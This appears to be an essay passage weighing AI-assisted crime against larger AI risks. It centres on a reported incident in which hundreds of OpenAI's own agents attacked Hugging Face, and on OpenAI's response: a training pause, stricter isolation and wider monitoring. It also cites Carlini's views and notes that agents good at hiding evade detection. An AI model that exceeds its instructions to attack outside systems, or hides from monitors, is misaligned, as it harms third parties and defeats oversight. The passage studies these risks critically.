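The Hugging Face attack led to action. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in one kind of training for its newest models, stricter isolation of test environments and much wider monitoring. The monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. OpenAI also kept its largest training run on hold until August 28. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed the company. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI also began rewriting its framework, but told reporters that the new measures were not simply a reaction to the incident. The early results from Astra had also alarmed the company.

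This is decent evidence that a visible failure can change how a company behaves. It is weaker evidence that crime would have the same effect, because the attackers were OpenAI's own agents and the company could not blame anyone else. When a criminal uses a model to rob a shop, the developer can close the account and treat the matter as settled.

Experience with AI-assisted crime could also mislead people about larger risks. The NCSC's advice to rely on good security practice is useful to a company facing thieves, but less useful to an AI developer whose agents already have legitimate access to its systems. A decade of small thefts might persuade governments that harm from AI always builds up slowly and leaves time to respond. Both worries are plausible, but nobody seems to have measured whether attention to AI crime takes attention away from larger risks.

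By contrast, Hughes and colleagues argue that talk of existential risk makes the technology look more powerful, which attracts investors and encourages regulation that only large companies can afford to follow. A company can profit from warnings about its own product. That is a reason to check the warnings against outside evidence, such as AISI's tests, but it doesn't make them false.

Carlini thinks that people should take present and future harms seriously together, and compares AI to a coal-fired power station. Its neighbours complain about the soot, while people far away worry about the climate, and both have reason to want less coal burned. Carlini adds that researchers have different skills, so someone who studies fraud would not necessarily be good at studying extinction, and that for now most work on one kind of harm also helps with the others. The autumn cases partly support this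 last point, because better monitoring of agents can expose both a thief's customer account and a model that exceeds its instructions.

The two aims can also conflict. Carlini's example is a rule that every computer chip must report its computations to a government. Someone who expects extinction might accept the loss of privacy, but the rule would be absurd as a measure against card theft. Carlini therefore suggests writing down in advance what evidence would change one's mind, so that people don't just get used to a gradual series of incidents. OpenAI's Critical threshold, set well in advance, worked roughly this way in August, when the company paused work on a model that might have crossed it.

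Detected crime gives the least warning about AI systems that are good at hiding. Most of the criminal campaigns in the public record were discovered because someone left a server or control panel exposed. Hugging Face took days to notice an attack by hundreds of agents that made little effort to hide, and OpenAI took even longer to realise that the agents were its own.
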